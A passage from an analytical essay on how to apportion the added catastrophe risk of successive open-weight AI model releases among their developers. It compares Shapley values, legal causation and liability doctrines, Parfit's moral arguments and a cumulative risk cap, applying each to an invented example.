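Symmetry is easier to dispute because it gives two models with identical effects identical shares, even if one developer spent months on safety tests and the other did none, or if one published first and the other copied. The economist H. Peyton Young, who later derived the same formula from different axioms, wrote that symmetry "calls for a judgment about what should be treated equally".

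### Everything depends on the risk of each subset

The formula takes v as given. Five releases form 32 subsets, and the history in the invented example gives the risk for only six: no releases, R1 alone, R1 with R2, and so on up to all five. An assessor has to assume or estimate the other 26, and different assumptions that fit the same history can give very different shares.

The risks might roughly add if the models help with unrelated harms. Each release's share would then be its own risk. R5, for example, would add 0.6 whatever else was public, so averaging over the possible release orders would give it a share of 0.6, the same as its step.

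Some models may be dangerous only in combination. Suppose model A is good at planning a cyberattack and model B is good at writing the code. Neither is much use to an attacker alone, but together they add 0.8. If A is released first, stepwise accounting assigns zero to A and 0.8 to B, and the reverse if B is released first. The Shapley value assigns 0.4 to each model, because each comes after the other in half of the possible orders.

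An equal split seems fairer, but A's developer will dislike that later releases can raise A's share. A's share was zero when it came out, and no test of A alone would have revealed a problem. B's release raised A's share to 0.4, and A's developer could not withdraw the weights in response. If someone then publishes C, a substitute for B, the total stays at 0.8, but A's share rises to about 0.53, while B and C get about 0.13 each. An attacker still needs A but can now choose between B and C, so A completes a working combination in four of the six possible orders.

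Assessors also have to decide which models count as players. If an open-weight model is dangerous only when someone uses it together with a closed one, it is assigned the whole increase in risk if the closed model is treated as background, and half if the closed model is also a player. Treating closed models as background makes sense when the goal is to divide the effect of open releases, but it can make an open-weight developer responsible for misuse that a closed provider failed to block.

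### When only the most capable model matters

The simplest assumption for models with overlapping abilities, used in the opening calculation, is that a set of releases is as dangerous as its most dangerous member. Economists call the cost-sharing version of this the airport problem. Airlines with planes of different sizes share a runway, which has to be long enough for the largest plane and then serves the smaller ones at no extra cost. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that a rule already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value for this problem.

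The rule divides the runway into stretches, and the planes that need a stretch share its cost equally. Averaging over arrival orders produces this equal split. If the planes arrive one by one and each pays for whatever extra runway it needs, the first plane to need a stretch pays for all of it. When four planes need that stretch, each is the first of the four to arrive in a quarter of the orders, so on average each pays a quarter of the cost.

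For releases, let c₁ be the increase that the least dangerous would cause alone, c₂ the increase from the next, and so on up to cₙ. The i-th release then bears

c₁/n + (c₂ − c₁)/(n − 1) + … + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(n − i + 1).

In the invented example, all five releases share the first 0.2 of risk, four share the next 0.3, three the next 0.4 and two the next 0.5, and the last 0.6 is assigned to R5 alone. R3's share is 0.2/5 + 0.3/4 + 0.4/3, or about 0.25. The table gives the shares after each release, including a sixth release, R6, that is an exact copy of R5.

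| Point in time (invented example) | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After R1 | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| After R2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | – | – | – | 0.5 |
| After R3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.62 | – | – | – | 0.9 |
| After R4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.85 | – | – | 1.4 |
| After R5 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.10 | – | 2.0 |
| After R6 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 2.0 |

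After R5, the shares are about 0.04, 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.10, which sum to 2.0 apart from rounding. R5 passed comfortably with a step of 0.6, but it would fail if the limit of 1.0 applied to shares instead of steps.

The airport literature also has a version of stepwise accounting. Thomson's survey *Cost allocation and airport problems* (2014) describes a rule under which each airline pays only for the runway it needs beyond what smaller planes already require. Applied to R1 to R5, this rule gives the stepwise increases. The airline with the largest plane would use the whole runway but pay for only the last few hundred metres, and an assessor who counts only the step treats R5's developer in much the same way.

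Two properties in Thomson's survey should reassure developers who accept the frontier assumption. No group of releases bears more than it would have added by itself, so R1 to R4 together bear 0.90, less than the 1.4 they had reached before R5. A release's share also stays the same however far a more dangerous release exceeds it. If R5 had added 20 instead of 2.0, R4's share would still be 0.50, and R5 would bear the whole difference.

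### Copies and crowds

R6's step is zero because everything it can do was already available. Under the Shapley value, R6's share is 0.66, and R5's share falls from 1.10 to the same amount.

If either of two releases could do the damage alone, then in most orders whichever comes first does it. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss a legal version of this problem in which two campers carelessly let their fires spread, and the fires merge and burn down a lodge. Either fire would have been enough, so a court that asked only whether the lodge would have survived without each one would excuse both campers. Ferey and Dehez argue that a cause can be unnecessary and still have made a positive contribution, which the Shapley value measures.

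The comparison with the second fire fits R6 less well, because R5 was already out and R6's developer knew it. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, say that two assassins who shoot at the same moment, each unaware of the other, are both responsible whichever bullet lands first. Most people would judge the second assassin's shot differently if the victim were already dead. But a copy is rarely as redundant as a shot at a corpse, since it may be cheaper to run or stay available longer than the original.

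The method therefore assigns copies a share of the total, but each share can still look negligible when there are many releases. If ten models stand at R5's level alongside R1 to R4, each of the ten bears about 0.18. Together they bear 1.76 of the 2.0, yet each one's developer can truthfully report a share below R1's original step of 0.2. Like a limit on steps, a limit on shares does not bound the total if the number of releases can grow.

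The shares of earlier releases also change with every new release. R4's share was 0.85 at release, then fell to 0.50 after R5 and 0.36 after R6, though its developer did nothing in between. New releases never raise an old share under the frontier assumption, but they can when models are dangerous in combination.

If each release's share were fixed on its release day, the shares would no longer add up to the total increase in risk. The first five releases had release-day shares of 0.20, 0.40, 0.62, 0.85 and 1.10, which sum to about 3.17, but the risk had risen by only 2.0. Every share in the record therefore needs a date, and comparisons between releases should use shares from the same date.

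### Orders that could not have happened

Averaging over all orders gives weight to histories in which R5 came first. A developer could object that such histories are impossible because later models build on earlier ones, as many models from Chinese labs built on Meta's Llama.

*The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (Faigle and Kern, 1992) extends the Shapley value to games in which some players must come before others. It allows only coalitions that respect this precedence and shows that suitably adjusted axioms still determine a unique value. If every release depends on the one before, the historical order is the only one left to average over. Each release's Shapley value then equals its stepwise increase, and R5's share is again 0.6.

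So if the objection ruled out every order except the actual one, it would restore the method that the Shapley value was meant to improve on. But it rarely rules out that many. An order is impossible only if it puts a model before another developer's release that was needed to build it. Rival labs often train models in parallel, and a company can build on its own earlier work without publishing it. For example, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.AI could have published only GLM-5.3.

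Even one such dependence makes a large difference. Suppose that R5's developer could not have built R5 without R4's published weights, and that the other releases were independent. Averaging over the 60 orders in which R4 comes before R5 gives R5 a share of 0.60 instead of 1.10, and R4 a share of about 1.00 instead of 0.50. R1, R2 and R3 keep their shares. R5's developer would meet a limit of 1.0 by proving that it had relied on R4, so it would have an incentive to exaggerate that reliance.

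Another treatment allows every order but changes v so that R5 adds nothing to a set without R4. R5's last 0.6 of risk then requires both models, so each is assigned half of it. R5's share falls to 0.30 and R4's rises to 1.15. R4's developer is assigned half of the harm from a model it never saw, on the ground that the harm could not have happened without R4.

This second treatment follows the logic of successive injuries in law. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, study cases in which one wrongdoer injures a victim and others then make the injury worse. The later harm would not have occurred without the earlier wrong. If the successive harms are d₁, d₂ and d₃, the Shapley value makes the wrongdoers pay

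d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3, d₂/2 + d₃/3, and d₃/3

respectively. In the airport problem, the largest plane pays most because it uses every stretch. Here the earliest wrongdoer tends to pay most, because all the harm depends on that person's act.

Ferey and Dehez show that an English court had reasoned in much the same way. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), a bank employee with a leg weakened by polio tripped on her employer's badly kept forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised an amputation. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first sum and a quarter of the second, and the hospital for the other three quarters. The ordinary Shapley value would have split the second sum equally. The court's division is a weighted Shapley value, with weights that reflect how much each party was at fault.

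The next table shows three readings of the same five releases. In the last column, each release depends on all the earlier ones, as in Ferey and Dehez's sequence of injuries.

| Release (invented example) | Risks add, or only the historical order counts | Only the most capable model matters, all orders count | Each release needs all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| R2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
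| R3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| R4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| R5 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.12 |

All three columns contain Shapley values and fit the observed history perfectly, yet R5's share is nine times as large in one column as in another. An assessor who reports "the Shapley share of R5" therefore tells readers very little without also describing the dependence between releases.

Real sequences probably fall between the last two columns. Open weights usually make a later model cheaper to develop or let it come out sooner, but its developer might have managed without them. If R4 brought R5 forward by six months, R4 could reasonably be assigned part of the risk during those six months, but hardly half of R5's extra risk permanently. Calculating R4's share would require a v that changes over time, which would be more accurate but considerably harder to estimate.

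### A group that could have acted together

A share of the risk is different from a share of the blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) examines blame, starting with a group whose members each make almost no difference. In its example, 100 fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and overfishes too. An earlier definition of blame gave each fisherman almost none, because none of them could have expected to save the fish by acting alone.

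Friedenberg and Halpern first assign blame to the group. They calculate how much coordination would have lowered the chance of the bad outcome, then reduce that figure according to how burdensome coordination would have been. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 100% to 20%, and that the burden of coordinating reduces the blame by a fifth. The group's blame is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the fishermen had no common language and could not have agreed on anything, the group's blame is close to zero.

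They then divide the group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, using Young's axioms. If the fishermen are all alike, each bears 0.0064. Each share is still tiny, but together they add up to the group's blame, which a hundred separate judgments of "almost none" concealed. Similarly, the ten developers' individual shares of 0.18 are informative only next to the total.

Five open-weight developers that meet at summits and sign joint commitments could have agreed on a common limit more easily than five that had never heard of each other. The first group is therefore more to blame on Friedenberg and Halpern's account, even if the releases and the added risk of 2.0 are the same in both cases.

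The result depends on what each person believed and what acting would have cost them. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, and five members vote no. If changing her vote would have cost one of the five 2,000 units, her blame is about 0.073. If it would have cost 500 units, her blame rises to 0.120, while the whole committee's blame stays at about 0.390. They leave open whose beliefs and costs to use. A developer's own estimate of what it would lose by withholding a model is an obvious candidate, but the developer has an incentive to inflate it.

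The philosopher Cooper denied that collective responsibility can always be divided. In the same way, the taste of a good stew comes from the combination of ingredients, and no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. Someone who agrees will reject the requirement that shares add up to the total. This position is reasonable for two models that are dangerous only together, because "half each" follows from symmetry and does not describe anything an assessor could find in either model.

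### How developers could respond

If shares had consequences, developers would try to reduce them.

The easiest way to get under a limit would be to split a release. If R5's developer published two near-identical versions, each would have a share of 0.66, below a limit of 1.0 that the single model exceeded. The developer's combined share would rise from 1.10 to 1.32, so splitting helps only if the limit applies to each release. Treating all of one developer's models as a single player removes the advantage.

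That remedy creates an incentive to merge. If R4 and R5 came from one company instead of two, their joint share would fall from 1.60 to 1.45, and R1 to R3 would bear the difference. Thomson reports a similar result for airports, where airlines gain by merging if the rule divides the cost among airlines first and then among each airline's planes. Companies are unlikely to merge for this reason, but they could easily publish a model jointly.

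A developer can also reduce its share by waiting, though by less than under stepwise accounting. The Shapley value averages only over orders of the releases that have already happened, so a model's share on its release day still depends on what others have published by then. R5 came fifth, and its share that day is 1.10. It would have been 2.0 if R5 had come first, 0.66 if it had come just after one equal rival, and 0.18 if it had been the tenth model at its level. The first follower's share does not fall to zero, as it would under stepwise accounting.

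R5's developer would even gain from being copied, since each copy reduces its share, and it could publish its training methods to encourage copying. Under the frontier assumption, the copies would add nothing to the total, so the developer's share would fall with no increase in the calculated risk. If copies do add some risk, because they are cheaper or harder to suppress, the developer would have reduced its share by increasing the actual risk.

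Some of this is unavoidable in any rule that divides the total exactly. Ferey and Dehez point out that good deterrence may require wrongdoers to pay more in total than the harm they caused. With two successive injuries, the first wrongdoer might have to pay d₁ + d₂ and the second d₂, which counts d₂ twice. R5 and R6 are similar because the last 0.6 of risk disappears only if both developers hold back. A regulator would have to charge each developer for the full 0.6, or 1.2 in total, to make both take all of it into account. Ferey and Dehez accept a trade-off between fairness and deterrence, and suggest choosing, among the fair divisions, the weights that give the best incentives. For open-weight releases, the Shapley value seems better suited to describing how a risk arose than to deciding what to charge for it.

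### Most of the subsets never existed

The number of subsets doubles with each release, so five releases have 32 subsets and thirty have about a billion. At most one more subset than the number of releases has ever existed, and the main difficulty is determining v for the rest. Computing power is a minor problem, since averaging over a few thousand random orders gives shares close to the exact ones.

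To value the empty subset, assessors have to imagine a world with no open releases. In the invented example, the amount attributable to open releases ranged from 0.8 to 1.7, depending on how that world was imagined. Assessors also have to imagine a separate history for every other missing subset.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, show how much such assumptions matter. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. If they brake, one has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the other a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. To find the risk for a subset of cars, Mu and Najib assume that any car outside it does its best to prevent a crash. The car more likely to stop if it brakes then bears 0.64 of the responsibility and the other 0.24. If they had assumed that cars outside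 the subset would not brake, a crash would have been certain for every subset, and there would have been no responsibility to divide. The same happens with open-weight models if an assessor assumes that someone else always publishes an equivalent.

Unlike judges and historians, assessors of open-weight models can test combinations that never occurred, such as R1 and R3 without R2. Testing every subset of twenty models is infeasible, but they form only 190 pairs. If interactions among three or more models don't matter, each release's share is the risk it adds alone, plus half of the extra risk (or minus half of the overlap) in every pair it belongs to.

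This shortcut works for models that are dangerous in combination but fails badly for copies. Three copies of R5 would each add 2.0 alone, and each of the three pairs would overlap by 2.0, so the estimated total is 6.0 − 6.0 = 0. An assessor should therefore identify near-copies first and use the airport form for them. Estimating risk from test results takes even more guesswork for a combination nobody has used than for a single model.

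The airport form needs only one number per release, and errors in the early numbers have little effect on the shares. Overstating R1's increase by 0.1 would raise R1's share by 0.02 and lower each of the others by 0.005. But an error in R5's level goes entirely to R5. The form is practical because it assumes there are no combinations or dependence between models, so an assessor who uses it should at least test the pairs most likely to be dangerous.

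The studies discussed here apply the Shapley value to runways, injuries, committees and cars, but not to open-weight releases. Before trying to divide the risk among releases, researchers could divide the rise in test scores in a single domain such as hacking, where evaluators have already tested several open-weight models on the same tasks.

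## Dividing the total by rules from law and ethics

To calculate Shapley values, assessors need risk figures for many combinations of releases that never existed. Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without this defendant's act. This question, called the but-for test, requires imagining only one change.

If only the most capable model matters, the but-for test assigns 0.6 of the invented rise of 2.0 to R5 and nothing to R1 to R4, which leaves 1.4 unassigned. Once R6, the exact copy of R5, is released, removing either one leaves the other, so the whole 2.0 is unassigned. Each of the six developers could then truthfully say that the risk would be just as high without its release.

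Meta put a but-for test into its release policy. Under its February 2025 framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If an attack becomes possible for anyone who has a model at R4's level, R4 meets the definition when it is released, but R5 does not, even if it makes the attack much easier. If two companies had finished models at R4's level in the same week, and each expected the other to release its model, neither model would have met the definition. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition, so the company may read it less literally.

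### More causes than the harm needs

A harm is overdetermined when its causes are more than enough to produce it. The but-for figure can then be small, as in an example from an online debate about marginal risk. Three developers are trying to build superintelligent AI, and each independently has an 80% chance of reaching a level that could kill everyone. The first to reach that level decides the outcome, and has a 10% chance of having made its AI safe enough. The chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28%. The chance of catastrophe would be 72% with one developer and 86.4% with two, so removing any one of the three lowers it by only 2.88 percentage points.

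The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, although an equal share of the total would be almost 30. Because the three developers are alike, the but-for test assigns 2.88 points to each, or 8.64 in all, and leaves more than 80 unassigned. The 2.88 figure is the correct reduction if one developer quits alone, but it badly understates their combined effect, because all 89.28 points would disappear if all three quit.

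### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which works better in such cases. As stated in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020), a condition is a cause if some set of conditions that actually held was enough to produce the result, and would not have been enough without that condition.

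The test applies to results that either happen or don't, whereas risk is a matter of degree. An assessor can still use it by dividing the rise of 2.0 into the five slices that the releases added, which gives every part of the rise at least one cause. Until R6 comes out, R5 is the only cause of the top slice, from 2.4 to 3.0, because it is enough alone and no weaker model reaches that slice. After that, R5 and R6 are both causes, because each is enough alone. Among the five original releases, R4 and R5 are both causes of the slice below, and all five are causes of the first 0.2. R1 isn't a cause of any higher slice, because any set of releases that reaches one would also reach it without R1.

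Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that definitions of this kind leave the reader to work out what "sufficient" means. R4 is never literally sufficient for an attack, which also takes a person, a motive and probably some equipment, so whether it counts as sufficient depends on which of these the assessor takes for granted. Halpern prefers to write equations for what depends on what and then apply a definition of cause to them. Two people can still write different equations and get different causes, but Halpern counts this as an advantage because they will then be arguing about which model describes the world better.

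### How much responsibility

NESS identifies causes but doesn't rank them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on this one. Something that is not a cause gets zero. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

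The first slice of the invented rise depends on any one of the five releases only if the other four are absent, so k is 4 and each release has a degree of 1/5. The degrees for the next four slices are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Multiplying each degree by the size of its slice and adding up the results for each release gives R1 to R5 exactly their Shapley shares.

This agreement depends on the assumption that only the most capable model matters. If two models add 0.8 when both are released and nothing when only one is, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the whole 0.8, while the Shapley value gives each 0.4. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one. In the close election, for example, the six voters' degrees add up to six. Because these degrees measure how critical each release was, they are unsuitable for dividing the total.

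Chockler and Halpern also discuss a case relevant to copies. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the equations include only who threw, both are causes. If they also include whose rock hit, Suzy is the only cause, although Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if an attacker used R5, then R6 played no part in that attack, even though it would have worked just as well. But a future attacker could use either model, so R6 can share responsibility for the risk of future attacks even if it has none for a particular catastrophe.

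Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they believe before acting. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the person holding it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose R5's developer thought there was a 50% chance that a rival would publish an equal model at the same time. Its expected degree of responsibility for the top slice would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75, so it would bear blame for 0.45 of the 0.6. This gives developers a reason to believe that rivals are always about to publish. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may instead ask what the person should have believed.

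Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, build that standard into their method. They consider AI systems that can pass hard cases to a human. If the system keeps a case it should have passed on and gets it wrong, they hold the system and the designers of its flagging mechanism responsible, even if the human would have made the same mistake. On a similar principle, R6's developer would be responsible for skipping its safety tests even if the results could not have changed the risk. Qi and colleagues also object that causal and Shapley methods assign more blame to larger contributors, which can clash with intuitions about teamwork, but assigning blame this way seems right for R1 and R5.

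### Market share

Besides overdetermined harm, which has more causes than it needed, courts deal with harm that may have had only one cause, which nobody can identify. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a claim about DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell said her mother's use of it had given her a tumour many years later. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she couldn't find out whose product her mother had taken.

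In an earlier California case, *Summers v. Tice*, two hunters carelessly fired towards a man, and one of them hit him in the eye. The court made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he hadn't caused it. Both possible culprits were in court in that case, but Sindell's appeal involved only five companies, and quite possibly none of them had made the drug in question. The judges adopted a new rule by four votes to three. If a plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the market, each maker pays a fraction of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the product that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

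The majority reasoned that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had done. The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay even when it very probably had not caused the plaintiff's injury. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the same court confirmed that each company owes only its own share, so the plaintiff cannot collect the shares of companies that are missing or bankrupt.

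Suppose R1 to R5 account for 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of downloads. The rule divides the total rise in proportion to these shares, so it assigns 0.60 to R1, the least dangerous, and only 0.20 to R5, the most dangerous. The rule worked for DES because every company sold the same drug, so a company's market share reflected the danger it had created.

In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused to extend the rule to handguns for much the same reason. The verdict under review had held three gun makers liable according to their national market shares, including 6.03% for Beretta. The court noted that guns are not identical and that the makers had marketed them differently, so their market shares did not necessarily match the risks they had created. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004) proposed that, when products differ, each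 company's share should reflect the level of risk its product posed. For AI models, one way to do this is to multiply each model's downloads by the risk it would add alone. R1's share then falls from 0.60 to 0.15, and R5's rises from 0.20 to 0.52.

American courts have mostly rejected or limited market share liability. *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a survey by Reed Smith, a law firm that openly welcomes the trend, cites decisions up to June 2026. Many states reject the rule altogether, and New York confines it to DES. California has not repudiated *Sindell*, but recent decisions there have declined to expand it. The main exception is New Hampshire, whose supreme court allowed a version of the rule in a 2015 case about a gasoline additive. Among open-weight models, the rule would suit R5 and R6, which are identical, much better than R1 to R5.

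### Asbestos and increased risk

English courts met a similar problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by breathing in asbestos fibres. If several employers exposed a worker to asbestos, nobody can prove which exposure caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords decided that materially increasing the risk was enough to make an employer liable. CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims* explains that each employer could then be liable for 100% of the damages.

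Four years after *Fairchild*, the House of Lords limited it in *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), ruling by four to one that each employer owed only a part of the damages, in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Parliament intervened within months. An amendment to the Compensation Act effectively reversed the judgment, according to Business Insurance's *Law changes Asbestos liability in the UK* (2007). A mesothelioma victim can again recover full damages from one employer, which may then seek contributions from the others. *Fairchild* is not a general rule of English law, and the UK Supreme Court has since written of a "Fairchild enclave" whose implications the courts are still working out.

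In practice, the two rules differ in who bears the loss when a defendant cannot pay. One of the companies that had exposed Barker was insolvent, and nobody could find an insurer for it. Under proportional liability, the victim's family loses that company's share, while under full liability the remaining defendants cover it. For R1 to R5, each developer's share could be proportional to the risk its model would have added alone. R4's developer would then owe 28% of any damages, which the victims would lose if it had closed or was beyond the court's reach. Full liability would protect them, but the bill would fall on whichever developer was richest and easiest to sue, which could well be the most careful one.

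| Release (invented example) | But-for test | Degree of responsibility, slice by slice | Market share by downloads | In proportion to the risk each would add alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| R2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| R3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| R4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| R5 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Total, apart from rounding | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

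Of the 3.0 catastrophes expected per 1,000 years, 1.0 would be expected without any of the releases. If one happens and nobody can tell why, the chance that the releases caused it is two-thirds, so a proportional rule should charge the developers, together, two-thirds of the damages. The New York judges made a similar point in *Hamilton*, noting that the trial court had put the extra risk from negligent marketing at 33% but awarded damages as if it were 100%.

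Williams and colleagues use asbestos to illustrate overdetermination. A worker spends time at five mines, none of which provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could be treated the same way, though they leave the full legal analysis to others. No mine counts as a cause under the but-for test, but all five do under NESS, because each belongs to a pair that would have been enough to cause the illness. Each mine's degree of responsibility is 1/4, since three others would have to provide protection before the illness depended on that mine.

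The analogy is good, but *Fairchild* dealt with an unknown cause, not a known surplus of causes. The biology may involve both. The Supreme Court noted that people once thought a single fibre might be enough, but that the disease may develop through six or seven genetic changes involving different fibres. Similarly, an attacker may have used one model that nobody can identify, or several models for different steps.

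In all these cases, the defendants had broken a legal duty, or the plaintiffs said they had. Publishing a model's weights isn't automatically a breach of duty, so a court would have to decide whether each release was one before dividing liability.

### Parfit's torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether an act can be wrong if nobody can notice its effect. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that turns up every victim's machine by an amount too small to feel. After a thousand presses, the victims are in severe pain, and each torturer has surely acted wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, at least when the person acting knows that enough others will do the same.

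Parfit also limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the slice of risk from 1.9 to 2.4, that group is R4's and R5's developers. R1's developer is not in it, so under Parfit's principle, publishing a model does not by itself make a developer guilty of all the harm.

Shelly Kagan replied in 2011 that there cannot be such a case. If the victims start with little pain and end in agony, some press must have changed how somebody felt. Each torturer risks making that press, and the expected harm is enough to make each press wrong without any appeal to sets of acts. Julia Nefsky answered that "feeling worse" is vague, so there may be no particular press at which the pain gets worse.

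Most decisions about open-weight models don't depend on whether Kagan or Parfit is right. A study may be unable to detect that a release adds 0.09 catastrophes per 1,000 years, but if each catastrophe would kill a million people (also an invented figure), that release kills 90 people a year on average. The developer has to weigh those deaths against the benefits under either view. The disagreement matters for exact copies, whose expected effect may be close to zero. In that case, Kagan's argument gives R6's developer almost no reason to withhold it, while Parfit's may give it one. A critic of Parfit could fairly object that withholding R6 would protect nobody and deprive people of a useful model.

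### Past harm and the next release

The objection is strong if R5 is already public, because its developer can no longer act differently, but much weaker if both models are still private. If each developer expects the other to publish and reasons that its own restraint would change nothing, both publish and the risk rises by 0.6. Each is right about the effect of holding back alone, but neither has considered offering to hold back if the other does.

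A developer deciding about its next release should therefore begin by applying the but-for test to the future and asking what will change if it publishes. It should consider how rivals are likely to react and what they might agree to. Shares of past risk are a poor guide to this decision. R6's Shapley share of 0.66 does not mean that withholding R6 would have lowered the risk by 0.66, and R1's share of 0.04 is no evidence that its developer's next model will be safe.

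For harm that has already happened, the but-for test is the worst of these rules whenever any one of several models would have been enough to cause it. NESS is better for identifying the causes, and the degree of responsibility is better for measuring how critical each one was. Dividing compensation by contribution to risk seems fairest if every developer can pay, and full liability seems fairest if victims would otherwise get little. Market share makes sense only for near-identical models. The choice of rule also affects future releases, because under a strict but-for test a developer could escape liability by making sure that someone else published an equivalent model.

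### When nobody knows which model it was

Investigators may never find out which model an attacker used. Someone running open-weight models on their own machine leaves no record with a provider, and when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it could not say what kind of model the attacker had used. *Hamilton* involved a similar gap in evidence, because the gun was never found. The judges held that missing evidence alone did not justify holding gun makers liable by market share.

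Release dates at least rule out some models. A developer that released its model after the attack can clear itself as easily as a company that began making DES too late to have produced the drug the plaintiff's mother took.

Harm from altered copies is harder to attribute. Suppose someone removes R4's refusals and reposts it, and an attacker uses the copy. If no other available model would have worked, the harm depended on R4's developer, the person who altered the model and the attacker, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If investigators obtain the file, they may be able to trace it to R4 by comparing parameters, but that won't work for a new model trained on R4's outputs.

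Even when the origin is clear, a developer could argue that it is too remote from the crime. The gun makers won *Hamilton* partly because their guns had passed through distributors, shops and sometimes thieves. The judges left open whether a maker could be liable for supplying dealers it knew were feeding the illegal market. An open-weight developer has no dealers to stop supplying and cannot choose who downloads its model, so its main control is deciding whether to publish. A court could treat this as a reason to excuse the developer or to demand more care before publication.

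If the model used in an attack remains unknown, a proportional rule can still divide responsibility among the developers of the models that were public that day. This would require a dated list of those models and their altered versions, with an estimate of how dangerous each one was at the time. It would be far better to compile the list before a catastrophe, because afterwards every developer on it would have a reason to dispute their entry.

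## Setting a cap on cumulative risk

A cumulative risk budget sets a limit before harm occurs, whereas courts divide damages afterward. Once releases have together raised risk above the fixed baseline by the permitted amount, nobody may publish a model that would raise it further.

### Running the budget

Whoever keeps the budget first records the baseline, including its date, its risk domain and the best estimate of the risk at that time. In the invented example, the estimate is 1.0 catastrophes per 1,000 years before R1. The keeper then chooses a cap on the added risk. If the cap is 1.5, the total risk may reach at most 2.5. The choice of cap depends on how much danger people will accept in return for open models, so it cannot be settled by measurement. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, thinks that deciding on acceptable trade-offs takes public debate.

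When a developer wants to publish a model, assessors estimate the total risk if that model were public, including the risk from people combining it with older models. They compare the cumulative increase in risk with the cap. If the release goes ahead, they record the new total and the evidence for it.

| Candidate (invented example) | Stepwise increase | Cumulative increase if published | Decision under a cap of 1.5 | Room left afterwards |
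|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Publish | 1.3 |
| R2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Publish | 1.0 |
| R3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Publish | 0.6 |
| R4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | Publish | 0.1 |
| R5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | Withhold | 0.1 |

The rules should also state in advance what happens when a model doesn't fit under the cap. R5's developer could still offer it through a programming interface or give vetted researchers access, two of the alternatives to full release that Tse and colleagues describe. The developer could also train a less dangerous version, for example by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available, although a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. If filtering brought R5 down to a level of 2.5, it would just fit under the cap.

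Cumulative risk can exceed the cap without any new release. For example, a better scaffold for R4 could raise the cumulative increase from 1.4 to 1.6. Nobody can withdraw R4, so only better defences could bring the risk back under the cap. A careful manager of the cap would therefore leave some of the allowance unused.

### Splitting R5, and waiting for better defences

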